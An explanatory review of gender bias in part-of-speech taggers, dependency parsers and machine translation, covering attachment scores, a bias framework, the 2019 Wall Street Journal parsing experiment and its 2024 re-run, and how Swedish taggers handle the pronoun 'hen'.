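# Gender bias in part-of-speech tagging, dependency parsing and machine translation

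## What taggers, parsers and translation systems do, and what gender bias in them means

A part-of-speech (POS) tagger is a program that labels each word of a text as a noun, verb, pronoun and so on. Some taggers also label features such as grammatical gender. A dependency parser links each word to the word it depends on, called its head, and labels the relation between them. A machine translation system converts text from one language into another.

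Developers train taggers, parsers and translation systems on existing text, which represents men and women unequally. Newspapers are a common source, and Go and Falenska (2024) note in *Is there Gender Bias in Dependency Parsing?* that most journalists are men. Stańczak and Augenstein (2021) report in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* that the available texts mainly discuss and quote men. Researchers use "gender bias" for several possible consequences of this imbalance, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

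### One sentence in three tools

The table shows the analysis of the sentence "The new nurse called a doctor from Madrid" with the labels of Universal Dependencies, an open project that applies one annotation scheme to many languages.

| Word | Tag | Head | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | DET (determiner) | nurse | det (determiner) |
| new | ADJ (adjective) | nurse | amod (adjectival modifier) |
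| nurse | NOUN | called | nsubj (subject) |
| called | VERB | none | root |
| a | DET | doctor | det |
| doctor | NOUN | called | obj (direct object) |
| from | ADP (preposition) | Madrid | case (case marker) |
| Madrid | PROPN (proper noun) | doctor | nmod (nominal modifier) |

Words such as "nurse" and "doctor" can be nouns or verbs, so a tagger has to use the neighbouring words to choose the right tag. In two standard English collections, 55% and 67% of the words in running text have more than one possible tag, according to Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities*. Taggers still reach about 97% accuracy on English, roughly the human level, compared with about 92% for a program that gives each word its most frequent tag.

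Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe the two main families of parsing methods in *Dependency Parsing*. A transition-based parser moves through the sentence from left to right and keeps a stack of words that still lack a head. At each step a classifier predicts one of three actions: put the next word on the stack, or draw a link in either direction between the top two words. Here the parser would stack "The", "new" and "nurse", then link "new" to "nurse", then "The" to "nurse". In its basic form the parser never backtracks, so an early mistake stays in the tree. A graph-based parser scores every possible head for every word and returns the tree with the highest total score.

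Taggers and parsers learn from a treebank, a collection of sentences with hand-checked tags and trees. Annotators either draw the trees themselves or correct a parser's output. The May release of Universal Dependencies (2026) contains about 2.34 million sentences. Developers normally train on one part of a treebank and test on another, so if men wrote most of the training sentences, they probably wrote most of the test sentences too. The published score then mainly reflects accuracy on men's writing.

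Two scores are standard for parsers. The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words to which the parser gives the right head. The labelled attachment score (LAS) is the share to which it gives both the right head and the right relation. Suppose a parser makes two mistakes in the example. It attaches "Madrid" to "called", as though the call came from Madrid, and it labels "doctor" as an indirect object, though it correctly attaches that word to "called". Seven of the eight words have the right head, so UAS is 7/8, or 87.5%. Six have both the right head and the right relation, so LAS is 6/8, or 75%.

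The widely used parser Stanza scores 90.7 UAS and 88.0 LAS on a treebank of English web text, as measured in *POS-Signature Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Dependency Parsing* (Afridi, Ali and Passarotti, 2026).

Translating the sentence into Spanish requires choosing a gender for the nurse and the doctor, which neither the tags nor the tree specify. "La nueva enfermera llamó a un médico de Madrid" has a female nurse and a male doctor. "El nuevo enfermero llamó a una médica de Madrid" has the reverse, and two more combinations are possible. All four are faithful to the English, which leaves both genders open. Spanish has to mark the nurse's gender on the article, the adjective and the noun.

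### Pipelines and end-to-end translation

In a classical pipeline, each tool uses the output of the one before. One program splits the text into words, a tagger labels each word's part of speech, a parser uses the tags to build a tree, and another program uses the tree, perhaps to extract who called whom. Errors therefore pass from one tool to the next. If the tagger labels "nurse" as a verb, the parser may find no subject for "called", and the extraction program may leave the nurse out of its output.

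A modern translation model has no such stages. The standard design, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026) set out in *Machine Translation*, has two parts that learn together from a large set of sentences paired with their translations. An encoder turns the source words x₁, …, xₙ into an internal representation h. A decoder then produces the translation one piece at a time, each piece depending on h and on the pieces already produced:

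h = encoder(x), yₜ₊₁ = decoder(h, y₁, …, yₜ)

Training adjusts the whole model to maximise P(y₁, …, yₘ | x₁, …, xₙ), the probability of the human translation given the source. The model uses no tagger or parser. The nurse's gender in the translation follows from the probabilities the model assigns to "el" and "la", and to "enfermero" and "enfermera"; the model has no separate field for it.

Findings about gender bias in taggers don't carry over to translation. A tagger that made more mistakes on women's writing would not cause a neural translation system to use masculine forms for doctors, and fixing the tagger would not change the translations. Unbalanced text may indirectly cause both problems, but each needs to be measured separately.

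### Where taggers and parsers survive in 2026

Large language models can tag and parse on request, but dedicated tools are still useful, partly because they are more accurate, at least in parsing. Afridi and colleagues gave two open-weight language models the same test sentences as Stanza, together with three worked examples chosen for their similar grammar. The better model reached 73.2 LAS, almost 15 points below Stanza. Neither model is among the strongest of 2026, so the gap could well be smaller with stronger models. Even this method relies on a conventional tagger to pick the examples.

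*Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It tested GPT-4 on 20 sentences with an ambiguous prepositional phrase, the same difficulty as "from Madrid" above. GPT-4 got 19 right and the older Stanford parser got 10, though 20 sentences is a very small test. All these scores measure agreement with a treebank's rules, and the same paper found that many of a smaller model's tagging "errors" were defensible analyses that merely broke an annotation convention.

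In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026) tested 48 language models on nine tasks and found high agreement with human labels on several. They see the advantage of prompting mainly in loosely defined categories and in historical or non-standard varieties, which existing software handles poorly. For well-defined tasks, dedicated tools can be efficient and give reproducible results. Dependency parsing still dominates many language-processing pipelines for similar reasons, according to *DPH Parser* (2026).

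Much of the current use of taggers and parsers is in research on language itself. *CAIT* (2026) is a toolkit for parsing conversations between children and adults, and its specially trained parsers clearly outperform general-purpose ones on such speech. Linguists who document endangered languages also use tags. For Irabu, a language of Japan's southern islands, *A POS Tier Is the Key to Automated Annotation* (2026) found that adding parts of speech more than halved the hand-annotated text that a model needed. The benefit depended on good tags, and adding tags had not yet significantly improved fully automatic annotation. Earlier treebank collections barely covered Africa, and *AfriSUD*, by Buzaaba, Dione and colleagues (2026), adds treebanks for nine African languages.

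### Grammatical gender and the gender of people

Grammatical gender divides nouns into classes, and other words must agree with the noun's class. French has two classes. Bantu languages, several of which Buzaaba and colleagues cover, have between ten and twenty. A noun's class need not match anything about the person it refers to. The Czech and Swedish words for "child" are neuter, and Spanish "persona" is feminine even when the person is a man.

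Stańczak and Augenstein distinguish grammatical gender from three other kinds. Referential gender is the gender a text conveys about a particular person, for example by using "she". Lexical gender is part of a word's meaning, as in "father" or "waitress". Social gender covers roles, expression and identity. It isn't limited to two categories, but most of the research they survey treats it as binary. Researchers often have to guess social gender from a name, which is unreliable because a name like Andrea is usually a man's in Italy and a woman's in Germany.

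Languages differ in how much their grammar marks gender. Spanish marks it on nouns, articles, adjectives and pronouns, so it is hard to describe a nurse at length without revealing or inventing a gender. English marks it mainly on third-person pronouns. Universal Dependencies' *Gender*, the guideline for English treebanks, reserves the feature for words like "he", "her" and "its" and leaves nouns unmarked, even those whose meaning includes a gender. A tagger trained on these treebanks therefore has no gender label, stereotyped or otherwise, to give "nurse". A Spanish tagger labels "enfermera" as feminine, but the form of the word already carries that information.

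Turkish and Basque nouns have no grammatical gender, and neither language has separate words for "he" and "she". Turkish "O hemşire" and Basque "Erizaina da" can each mean "She is a nurse" or "He is a nurse". Anyone translating them into English has to choose a pronoun, just as anyone translating "the nurse" into Spanish has to choose a masculine or feminine ending. Translation in the opposite direction can lose the information about the person's gender.

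### Three meanings of gender bias

One meaning of gender bias is that a tool is more accurate on text by writers of one gender than of another. This bias affects the writer, so the test compares the tool's accuracy, or UAS and LAS for parsers, on text by women and text by men, regardless of whom the text is about. Go and Falenska could not reproduce a well-known 2019 result of this kind for parsers.

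Another kind of bias is the failure to recognise certain words. A tagger might label a recently coined pronoun such as "xe" as a noun, regardless of who wrote the sentence. Overall accuracy hardly reflects this problem. If the pronoun makes up one in 10,000 words in a test set, tagging it wrong every time lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. But the tool then fails in nearly every sentence about a person who uses that pronoun.

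In work on translation, gender bias most often means a skewed choice of gender for the person described. A system that always translates "nurse" as the feminine "enfermera" and "doctor" as the masculine "médico" may produce a fluent and acceptable translation of any one ambiguous sentence. The pattern is visible only across many sentences. When the English specifies the doctor's gender, as in "The doctor finished her shift", using "médico" is also a mistranslation.

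### Separating sources from effects

Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019) offer a way to distinguish these meanings in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*. They complain that much research treats the symptoms of bias without examining where the bias comes from. Their framework separates two effects on predictions from four origins.

The effects are disparities with respect to a human attribute A, such as gender. Write Y for the true or intended outcome, Ŷ for the model's prediction, and ≁ for "is dissimilar to". An outcome disparity exists when the distribution of predictions departs from an ideal one:

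Q(Ŷ | A) ≁ P(Y | A)

An error disparity exists when the size of the error, ε = |Y − Ŷ|, differs between two groups i and j:

Q(ε | Aᵢ) ≁ Q(ε | Aⱼ)

For a tagger, ε is 0 if the tag is right and 1 if it is wrong, so the second formula compares error rates.

Measuring outcome disparity requires an ideal distribution, whereas error disparity requires only a correct answer for each case. The result depends heavily on the ideal chosen. Shah and colleagues propose to measure the distance between ideal and prediction as D = 2(log p(Y | A) − log p(Ŷ | A)), which is zero when the two agree. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system uses the masculine form for 5% of nurses whose gender is ambiguous. If the ideal is an even split, D for the masculine form is 2(ln 0.50 − ln 0.05), or about 4.6. If the ideal is a workforce in which 10% of nurses are men, D falls to about 1.4. Shah and colleagues leave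 the choice to the researcher and suggest that people who can't agree on a distribution may at least agree on a direction of change. It is not obvious how either ideal would count a translation that avoids gender or offers both forms.

The four origins of bias arise at different stages of building a model. Selection bias arises when the people who produced the training data differ from the people whose text the model will process. Label bias comes from the annotations, for instance when annotators apply their own stereotypes. Semantic bias is found in the numerical representations of words, which reflect that texts mention male doctors and female nurses more often than female doctors and male nurses. Overamplification happens during training, when a model exaggerates a difference in its data.

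Under the scheme, Go and Falenska classify unequal accuracy by author gender as selection bias that shows up as error disparity. A skewed choice of gender in ambiguous sentences is an outcome disparity, and its most likely origins are semantic bias and overamplification. When a pronoun determines the correct gender, a skewed choice can also be an error disparity, because a researcher can count how often the system gets the gender wrong for women and for men.

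Unrecognised words fit the framework less well. They produce an error disparity only if A stands for the pronoun or title of the person described, whereas most of the framework's examples of error disparity concern the text's author. The origin could be selection bias, if the training text hardly contains the word, or label bias, if annotators tagged it inconsistently. The remedy for selection bias is more text containing the word, while label bias requires better annotation.

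Shah and colleagues also argue that bias is a property of a model in a given application, not of the model alone. A translation system that makes every doctor masculine would get every doctor's gender right in letters from a clinic whose doctors are all men, but it would misgender every female doctor at another clinic.

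## Whether taggers and parsers are more accurate for men's or women's writing

If a tagger learns mostly from men's sentences, it may make more mistakes on women's. Testing this requires text with hand-checked tags or trees and a record of the writers' gender. Go and Falenska knew of only two such treebanks, both of which come from newspapers and label writers only as women or men. Taggers can also be tested on two small sets of customer reviews, one in English and one in German.

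### Taggers tested on customer reviews

*Tagging Performance Correlates with Author Age* (Hovy and Søgaard, 2015) is mainly about age. Hovy and Søgaard trained taggers on the Penn Treebank, which is largely *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1989, and on the German TIGER treebank, which is *Frankfurter Rundschau* articles from the early 1990s. The two newspapers' readers were on average 55 and 47 years old, respectively, so Hovy and Søgaard expected the taggers to work better on older people's writing.

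To find out, they hand-tagged 600 sentences in each language from Trustpilot, a website where customers review companies. They sampled equal numbers of reviews by women and men, under 35 and over 45, in two regions of each country, so that a difference between age groups would not be mistaken for a difference between genders. They then ran two taggers, TreeTagger and a model built with the CRF++ software, and measured the percentage of words each tagged correctly.

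| Language | Tagger | Women | Men | Over 45 | Under 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | TreeTagger | 88.21 | 88.53 | 89.39 | 87.42 |
| German | CRF++ | 86.78 | 86.11 | 87.04 | 85.93 |
| English | TreeTagger | 87.97 | 88.19 | 88.26 | 87.92 |
| English | CRF++ | 88.08 | 88.55 | 88.40 | 88.23 |

Both taggers were more accurate on the older group's text in both languages, and three of these four differences were statistically significant. The gender differences were not consistent. TreeTagger was slightly more accurate on men's text in both languages, as was CRF++ in English. In German, CRF++ was 0.67 percentage points more accurate on women's text, which was the only significant gender difference. The accuracy of CRF++ differed more between the two German regions, by 0.92 points.

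Age clearly mattered more than gender in German. The English results are less clear, since the gender gap averaged over the two taggers (0.34 points) is slightly larger than the age gap (0.25). At least one English age gap of 0.34 points or less counted as significant while a gender gap of 0.47 did not, which is odd for groups of roughly equal size.

Chance could produce gaps of this size. Suppose the 600 sentences average 20 words, so that each gender contributes about 6,000 words. If errors on different words are independent, the 95% margin for a difference between two accuracies near 88% is

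1.96 × √(2 × 0.88 × 0.12 / 6,000) ≈ 0.012,

or about 1.2 percentage points. By this rough estimate only TreeTagger's age gap in German, 1.97 points, is clearly more than chance, and the German advantage for women is well within the margin. Hovy and Søgaard's own test, which repeatedly resampled the data, was less cautious.

Hovy and Søgaard's analysis of the age gap suggests how an author's characteristics could affect a tagger. Younger people used more grammatical sequences built around verbs and particles, while older people used more built around nouns, as is common in newspapers. In informal German, a writer may also drop the pronoun and begin with the verb, as in "Kann mich nicht beschweren" ("Can't complain"). Statements in newspapers rarely begin that way, and the capital letter makes the verb look like a German noun. Unfamiliar vocabulary was not the cause of the gap, since younger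 reviewers used no more words missing from the training data than older ones did. Hovy and Søgaard made this comparison only for age, so they don't explain why CRF++ would be more accurate on German women's reviews.

A later test on the same 600 English sentences found almost no gender gap. Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018), in *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations*, trained a neural tagger first on English web text and then on part of the reviews. The tagger was 90.9% accurate on women's sentences and 91.1% on men's. The age gap was again larger, with 91.4% accuracy for the over-45s and 89.9% for the under-35s.

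Li and colleagues then tried to remove information about the author from the tagger. They added a discriminator, a small network that tries to guess the author's gender and age from the tagger's internal representation of a sentence. The tagger's parameters θ_M and the discriminators' parameters θ_D pull in opposite directions:

min over θ_M, max over θ_D of: L(ŷ, y) − λ Σᵢ L(b̂ᵢ, bᵢ)

Here L measures prediction error, y stands for the correct tags, and the bᵢ are the author's gender and age. The discriminators learn to reduce their errors, while the tagger learns a representation that is useful for tagging but makes the author's gender and age hard to predict. The weight λ was 0.001.

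With this training, accuracy rose to 92.2% for women and 92.1% for men. The gender gap shrank from 0.2 to 0.1 points and changed direction, which is about what one would expect if there had been no real gap. The age gap fell from 1.5 to 0.3 points. Accuracy improved for every group, and Li and colleagues suspect that the extra term simply kept the tagger from fitting its training sentences too closely. If so, the improvement is little evidence that information about gender had been doing harm.

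### The 2019 experiment on the *Wall Street Journal*

The best-known result on this question comes from *Women's Syntactic Resilience and Men's Grammatical Luck* (Garimella, Banea and colleagues, 2019), which varied the gender of the writers in both the training text and the test text.

The Penn Treebank does not list who wrote its articles, so the team looked up its 2,499 *Wall Street Journal* articles in a newspaper database and found usable author names for 1,006. They inferred gender from first names, using a list compiled from Facebook profiles and US records of baby names. Where the two sources disagreed, they searched for the author online. Dropping unresolved names and jointly written articles left 886 articles by 96 women and 283 men. The women had written 7,282 sentences and the men 19,400.

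A parser trained on all the men's sentences would have had a large advantage just from seeing more text, so the team selected 7,282 of those sentences that were similar in length to the women's. They built three training sets with equal numbers of sentences: one by women, one by men, and one with half from each. They trained SyntaxNet, Google's transition-based neural system, on each set and tested it on text by women, by men and by both. The table gives tagging accuracy and LAS.

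| Measure | Text tested | Trained on women | Trained on men | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging accuracy | Women's | 95.90 | 95.47 | 95.96 |
| Tagging accuracy | Men's | 95.03 | 96.08 | 95.47 |
| Tagging accuracy | Mixed | 95.49 | 95.74 | 95.81 |
| LAS | Women's | 83.17 | 83.12 | 83.46 |
| LAS | Men's | 81.15 | 83.21 | 82.53 |
| LAS | Mixed | 82.01 | 83.11 | 83.03 |

LAS on women's sentences varied by only 0.34 points across the training texts. On men's sentences it varied by 2.06 points and was highest after training on men's writing alone. Tagging accuracy showed the same pattern, but more weakly. Garimella and colleagues called the stability of the results for women the "resilience" of women's syntax. They wrote that men had "lucked out" because most of the *Journal*'s writers were men, and that a more balanced or more female treebank could have lowered accuracy on men's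 writing considerably.

Parsers and taggers trained on a mix of men's and women's text were more accurate on women's text than on men's. Those trained only on men's text were more accurate on men's text, by 0.61 points in tagging and 0.09 in parsing. None of the training sets matched the treebank's ratio of nearly three sentences by men to every one by a woman, so the experiment did not directly measure the bias of a parser trained on the whole treebank.

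Garimella and colleagues suggest that women's writing is more varied than men's and therefore benefits from a mixed training set. However, they did not measure variety, and their results for individual tags point to another possible explanation. The largest differences they report for individual tags are in proper nouns. On men's text, the tagger trained on men labelled 95.26% of proper nouns correctly and the one trained on women 90.10%. On women's text, the tagger trained on women labelled 94.97% correctly and the one trained on men 91.60%.

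If one word in ten is a proper noun, a plausible figure for business news, those differences account for about half of the tagging gap between the two training sets on men's text and about three-quarters of it on women's. The names a journalist uses depend heavily on the companies and people they cover. To compare subject matter, Garimella and colleagues sorted the text into ten automatically derived topics and found a correlation of 0.85 between the men's and women's distributions. But ten topics are coarse enough that two reporters could both write about "markets" and mention few of the same companies.

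Some of the largest differences in parsing involve relations that are rare in most text. For clausal subjects, as in "What she said surprised them", LAS on men's text was 25.20 when the parser was trained on mixed text and 36.13 when it was trained on men's text. A test set of 728 sentences probably contains few such clauses, so parsing a handful of them differently could change the score by several points.

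The number of writers was also small. The team put all of each author's sentences in either the training text or the test text, so that a parser couldn't benefit from having learned an individual's style. With 96 women and a tenth of the material held out, each test would therefore have covered only about ten women, and a couple of prolific writers with unusual habits could change the average. The team repeated the procedure with five divisions of the data and averaged 25 runs in total, but reported no significance tests.

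### The 2024 re-run

Go and Falenska repeated the parsing experiment because the 2019 result had become a standard citation for gender bias at the level of grammar. They used the same part of the Penn Treebank and balanced it in the same way. SyntaxNet was impractical to run on modern systems, so they wrote their own version of its transition-based design. To see whether the pattern held more widely, they added a graph-based parser with a similar neural network, and German sentences from TIGER, 3,550 by women and 15,184 by men.

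Neural networks start from random numbers, so two runs on identical data can give different scores. Go and Falenska therefore trained each parser six times with different random seeds and tested whether the differences were statistically significant. The table gives the average LAS.

| Parser and language | Text tested | Trained on women | Trained on men | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transition-based, English | Women's | 85.24 | 84.58 | 85.11 |
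| Transition-based, English | Men's | 83.03 | 83.70 | 83.73 |
| Transition-based, German | Women's | 76.67 | 76.66 | 77.10 |
| Transition-based, German | Men's | 73.02 | 73.89 | 74.01 |
| Graph-based, German | Women's | 75.72 | 75.04 | 75.30 |
| Graph-based, German | Men's | 72.36 | 73.37 | 73.31 |

In the 2019 results, mixed training was best for women's text and training on men's text was best for men's. In the English re-run, training on women's text was best for women's text, and mixed training was marginally ahead for men's. The German transition-based parser's results were closer to the 2019 results, at least in UAS, but the differences that matter for the 2019 claim were not significant. The German graph-based parser's results were more like those of the English re-run.

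The difference behind the idea that women's syntax is "resilient", or less sensitive to the choice of training text, also became much weaker. In English it was no longer noticeable, as LAS now varied across the training sets by 0.66 points on women's text and 0.70 points on men's.

In every comparison, parsers were more accurate on women's sentences than on men's, whatever text they were trained on. The gap was about 1 to 2 points of LAS in English and 2 to 4 in German. Go and Falenska attribute it to the way the 2019 team had balanced the data rather than to a bias against men.

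### How balancing made men's sentences longer

Before balancing, women's and men's sentences were almost equally long. Garimella and colleagues counted 175,107 tokens (words and punctuation marks) in the women's 7,282 sentences and 461,742 in the men's 19,400, averages of 24.0 and 23.8. They balanced the data by selecting 7,282 of the men's sentences, but these had 202,144 tokens, an average of 27.8, which made them more than 15% longer than the women's.

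The procedure sorted both sets from longest to shortest. For each woman's sentence, it selected a man's sentence between 0.75 and 1.25 times as long. If no suitable sentence remained, it took the next one with 5 to 30 tokens. The description does not include a rule for choosing among several suitable sentences, but a program working down a sorted list would naturally take the longest.

For example, suppose women wrote three sentences, of 30, 20 and 10 words, and men wrote nine, of 36, 30, 24, 24, 20, 16, 12, 10 and 8 words. Both sets average 20 words. For the 30-word sentence, the program can choose a men's sentence of 22.5 to 37.5 words, and it takes the one with 36. For the 20-word sentence it takes one with 24, and for the 10-word sentence it takes the one with 12. Every pair is within the tolerance, but the men's selected sentences average 24 words. The bias arises because men have more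 sentences to choose from and the program takes the longest one within the tolerance. A random sample of the men's sentences would have kept the lengths nearly equal without any matching.

In their own copy of the data, Go and Falenska found that men's English sentences were on average 0.24 tokens shorter than women's before balancing and 3.19 tokens longer afterwards. In German the difference went from 0.13 tokens shorter to 2.41 longer. Sentences of more than 30 tokens made up about 28% of both the women's and the men's original English text, but 40% of the men's text after balancing. (Go and Falenska describe a tolerance of 15% where the original has 25%, which may be why their difference is a little smaller than the 3.7 tokens implied by the 2019 counts.)

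Longer sentences are usually harder to parse. *Analyzing and Integrating Dependency Parsers* (McDonald and Nivre, 2011) attributes this mainly to the complex constructions that long sentences contain, such as several clauses or many prepositions and conjunctions. Long sentences also give a transition-based parser more chances to make an early mistake that causes later ones. *It Depends* (Choi, Tetreault and Stent, 2015) compared ten English parsers and found unlabeled attachment scores (UAS) between 93.5 and 95.5 on sentences under 10 tokens, but between 81.7 and 86.6 on sentences over 50.

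Sentence length is therefore a confound, because it differs between the two groups and affects accuracy on its own, but how much of the gap it explains is less certain. The figures from Choi and colleagues imply that UAS falls by very roughly 0.2 points per additional token. At that rate, a difference of 3.19 tokens would lower UAS by about 0.6 points, compared with a gap of 1.23 points for the English parser with mixed training. In German, a difference of 2.41 tokens would lower it by about 0.5 points, compared with gaps of 2.8 points for the transition-based parser and 1.9 for the graph-based one.

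This probably underestimates the effect. Long sentences contribute more words to the score, and the simpler parsers in the re-run may lose more accuracy on them than the parsers Choi and colleagues tested. Still, the German gap looks large for a length difference of two or three words, so length is the obvious explanation but may not be the only one. Go and Falenska attribute the whole gap to the balancing, but they don't report a run on sentences of properly matched length, which would have shown whether length explains the whole gap.

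The flaw also doesn't fully explain the 2019 pattern. Go and Falenska followed the same balancing steps and produced the same kind of imbalance, but did not find the pattern again. The imbalance meant that the 2019 parser had about 27,000 more tokens and more long sentences to learn from when it was trained on men's writing than on women's. Both differences could have contributed to the low score of 81.15 for a parser trained on women's writing and tested on men's. But the two experiments must also differ in some other way, whether through chance, the software or how the data was divided.

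Sentence length may be less of a confound with newer parsers. *Deep Contextualized Word Embeddings in Transition-Based and Graph-Based Dependency Parsing* (2019) tested parsers on 13 languages with and without ELMo and BERT, models that represent each word in the context of its sentence. Without these models, accuracy fell as sentences got longer. Adding them made the decline less steep in almost every language, and parsers sometimes scored higher on sentences of 21 to 30 words than on very short ones. That reversal came partly from pooling languages with different typical sentence lengths. Go and Falenska avoided such models to stay close to the original, so sentence length probably affected their parsers more than it would affect a current one.

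### What the re-run could not test

Go and Falenska re-ran only the parsing experiment, so they provide no new tagging scores. The 2019 tagging results have the same imbalance in sentence length and the same lack of significance tests, which are good reasons to doubt them. The small gender gaps on customer reviews don't settle the question either, because neither of those studies compared taggers trained on women's text with taggers trained on men's.

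Go and Falenska also rewrote the original parser, SyntaxNet, without its beam search, a method that keeps several partial analyses open instead of committing to one at each step. They argue that leaving it out is unlikely to affect a comparison between genders. That is plausible, but beam search helps most where early mistakes do the most harm, as in long sentences, and the men's and women's text differed in sentence length.

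The division of the data may matter more. The 2019 team kept the same author from appearing in both the training and the test text. Go and Falenska don't mention separating authors. They used 80% of the sentences for training, 10% for choosing the best version of each parser and 10% for testing. If they divided the sentences at random, the same journalist, and even the same article, could appear in both the training and the test text.

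Such an overlap would favour parsers trained and tested on the same gender. The women's training set might contain half of an article whose other half is in the women's test set, but the men's training set could not. The English results show this pattern, with statistically significant differences for both genders. On women's text, training on women gave a UAS of 86.84 and training on men gave 86.17. On men's text, training on men gave 85.39 and training on women gave 84.73. These differences could reflect real differences between women's and men's syntax, but they could just as well come from authors and subjects shared between the training and test sets.

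The re-run added tests for statistical significance, a second language and a second kind of parser, but unlike the original experiment, it did not keep authors apart or use several test sets.

The significance tests also show only whether a result holds across six runs with different random seeds on the same sentences, not whether it would hold for other journalists. They have little power as well. Go and Falenska used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which with six pairs of scores can reach the usual 5% level only if all six pairs differ in the same direction, so it could easily miss a small but real difference. The re-run is strong evidence that the 2019 finding is unreliable, but much weaker evidence that author gender makes no difference.

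A better experiment would separate authors, match sentence lengths without favouring either end of the range, re-split the data many times, and test taggers as well as parsers. Ideally, it would also use more recent text, since both treebanks consist of newspaper articles more than 30 years old. None of the tests described here measured accuracy for non-binary writers.

### Whether men and women write differently enough to matter

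A gap in accuracy is more likely if women and men use different grammar, and some research suggests that they do. Johannsen, Hovy and Søgaard (2015) studied this across languages in *Cross-lingual Syntactic Variation over Age and Gender*. Hovy and Søgaard summarise the results as showing that parts of dependency trees correlate with the author's age and gender even when the words are removed, often in several languages. A difference in vocabulary alone, such as a preference for certain adjectives, could not produce that result.

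Garimella and colleagues cite similar findings from a 2002 study by Mondorf. Women used more clauses of cause, condition and purpose, such as those with "because" or "if", and men used more concessive clauses, such as those with "although". A parser trained on few examples of one of these constructions might parse it badly.

Other studies suggest that gender may not be the cause of such differences. The survey *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015) describes two of them. Herring and Paolillo compared blogs of the same genre and found no significant relation between gender and the features that earlier research had linked to it, though their sample was fairly small. When Gianfortoni, Adamson and Rosé controlled for bloggers' occupations, features that had previously predicted gender no longer did.

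Newspapers have the same problem. If editors assign women and men to different kinds of story, a parser may do better on one group because of the kind of story they write. Controlling for genre would then be the right way to find out whether gender itself affects grammar. But a woman whose articles a parser handles badly is still at a disadvantage, even if the cause is her assignment.

Grammatical differences between men's and women's writing do not necessarily lead to differences in accuracy. Conditional clauses, for example, may be more common in women's writing but still common enough in men's for a parser to learn them. Accuracy depends more on whether a construction is both rare in the training text and difficult to analyse. Go and Falenska therefore recommend studying specific syntactic differences instead of relying on average scores, which can also hide failures on particular words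 such as new pronouns.

Much larger gaps appear when a group's language differs strongly from the training text. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016) tested SyntaxNet, the parser from the 2019 gender experiment, on tweets in African-American English and on "white-aligned" tweets, whose language is associated with white Americans. The annotator did not know which group a tweet belonged to. The parser was 80.4% accurate on the white-aligned tweets and 64.0% on the African-American English tweets. This 16.4-point gap is about eight times the largest difference that Garimella and colleagues found between training sets.

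## Pronouns and word forms that the tools misread

Swedish has a gender-neutral pronoun, "hen", alongside "hon" (she) and "han" (he). Swedes use it for non-binary people and for anyone whose gender is unknown or irrelevant, and the Swedish Academy added it to its glossary in 2015. In *Computer, enhence*, Björklund and Devinney (2023) tested five Swedish taggers on the word. Two of them never labelled it as a pronoun, though all five recognised "hon" and "han" every time.

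### How a new pronoun gets the wrong tag

A tagger learns from its training text which tags each word can have. For an unknown word, it has to rely on spelling and the neighbouring words. Unknown words are usually nouns, verbs or names, because new ones appear all the time. Pronouns are a small and nearly fixed set, and almost all of them occur many times in the training text, so the tagger doesn't learn to tag unfamiliar words as pronouns. The Swedish pronoun "hen" is further complicated by also being an archaic noun for a whetstone.

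All five taggers were trained on the Stockholm-Umeå Corpus, about a million words of hand-tagged text from the 1990s in which "hen" never occurs as a pronoun. Efselab, a small and fast tagger, learned only from labelled text. The three taggers from the software package spaCy and KB-BERT, which builds on a language model from the National Library of Sweden, also draw on newer, unlabelled text, some of which probably contained "hen".

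The test sentences were the same for each pronoun, so context could not explain any difference. Each pronoun occurred 208 times. The table's last column gives the share of all words that each tagger labelled correctly in ordinary text.

| Tagger | "hen" | "hon" and "han" | All words, ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| efselab | 0% | 100% | 97.8% |
| spaCy, small | 0% | 100% | 91.6% |
| spaCy, medium | 82% | 100% | 94.2% |
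| spaCy, large | 75% | 100% | 94.6% |
| KB-BERT | 99% | 100% | 99.3% |

On ordinary text efselab beat all three spaCy taggers, yet it got "hen" wrong every time.

Unlabelled text can help because a language model can learn from it that "hen" appears in the same positions as "hon" and "han". In *How Conservative are Language Models?*, Brandl, Cui and Søgaard (2022) found signs of this in another Swedish model. In the model's first layer, the representation of "hen" was far from those of "hon" and "han", much like that of the unrelated word for "book", but in the middle and top layers it was close to them.

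That kind of learning may not be enough. KB-BERT missed only two of the 208 cases, both the possessive "Hens" capitalized at the start of a sentence, but its accuracy on "hen" fell to 94.1% on a larger and more varied set of sentences.

### Repairing a Swedish tagger

Björklund and Devinney chose to repair efselab, which has a vocabulary that lists each word's possible tags and a statistical model that chooses among them. Adding training sentences would not have been enough, because the vocabulary also has to list "hen" as a pronoun.

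Hand-tagged text containing "hen" was not available, so Björklund and Devinney made new sentences by copying existing ones from the corpus and replacing "hon" and "han" with "hen". They replaced a word only if its hand-checked tag was a pronoun, since "Hans" can mean "his" but is also a man's name. "She or he" became "hen or hen", which they shortened to "hen" by hand. This produced 11,370 sentences, and they set aside 9,096 for training. Adding 227 of these made "hen" about 2% as common as the gendered pronouns, which they considered a reasonable estimate of modern usage.

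They then tested whether better tags helped a parser. The efselab pipeline includes MaltParser, a transition-based parser that chooses each action partly based on the words' tags. They did not retrain the parser, so any change in its output came from the tags. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last three columns cover only the parser's results for "hen" itself.

| Version of the tagger | Tags: "hen" | Tags: all words, ordinary text | Parser: right head (UAS) | Parser: right relation | Parser: both (LAS) |
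|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 80.7 | 65.3 |
| Edited vocabulary | 88.7 | 97.9 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 69.3 |
| Plus 227 sentences | 100 | 97.7 | 72.2 | 89.2 | 69.3 |
| Plus 1,137 sentences | 100 | 97.7 | 72.7 | 90.3 | 69.9 |
| Plus 9,096 sentences | 100 | 97.7 | 72.2 | 90.9 | 70.5 |

Editing the vocabulary produced most of the improvement, without any new training sentences. The tagger had already learned from "hon" and "han" where pronouns occur, and it could now apply this to "hen". Adding the 227 sentences to the training data closed the remaining gap but lowered accuracy on ordinary text by about 0.15 percentage points, or some 35 words in a test set of 23,319.

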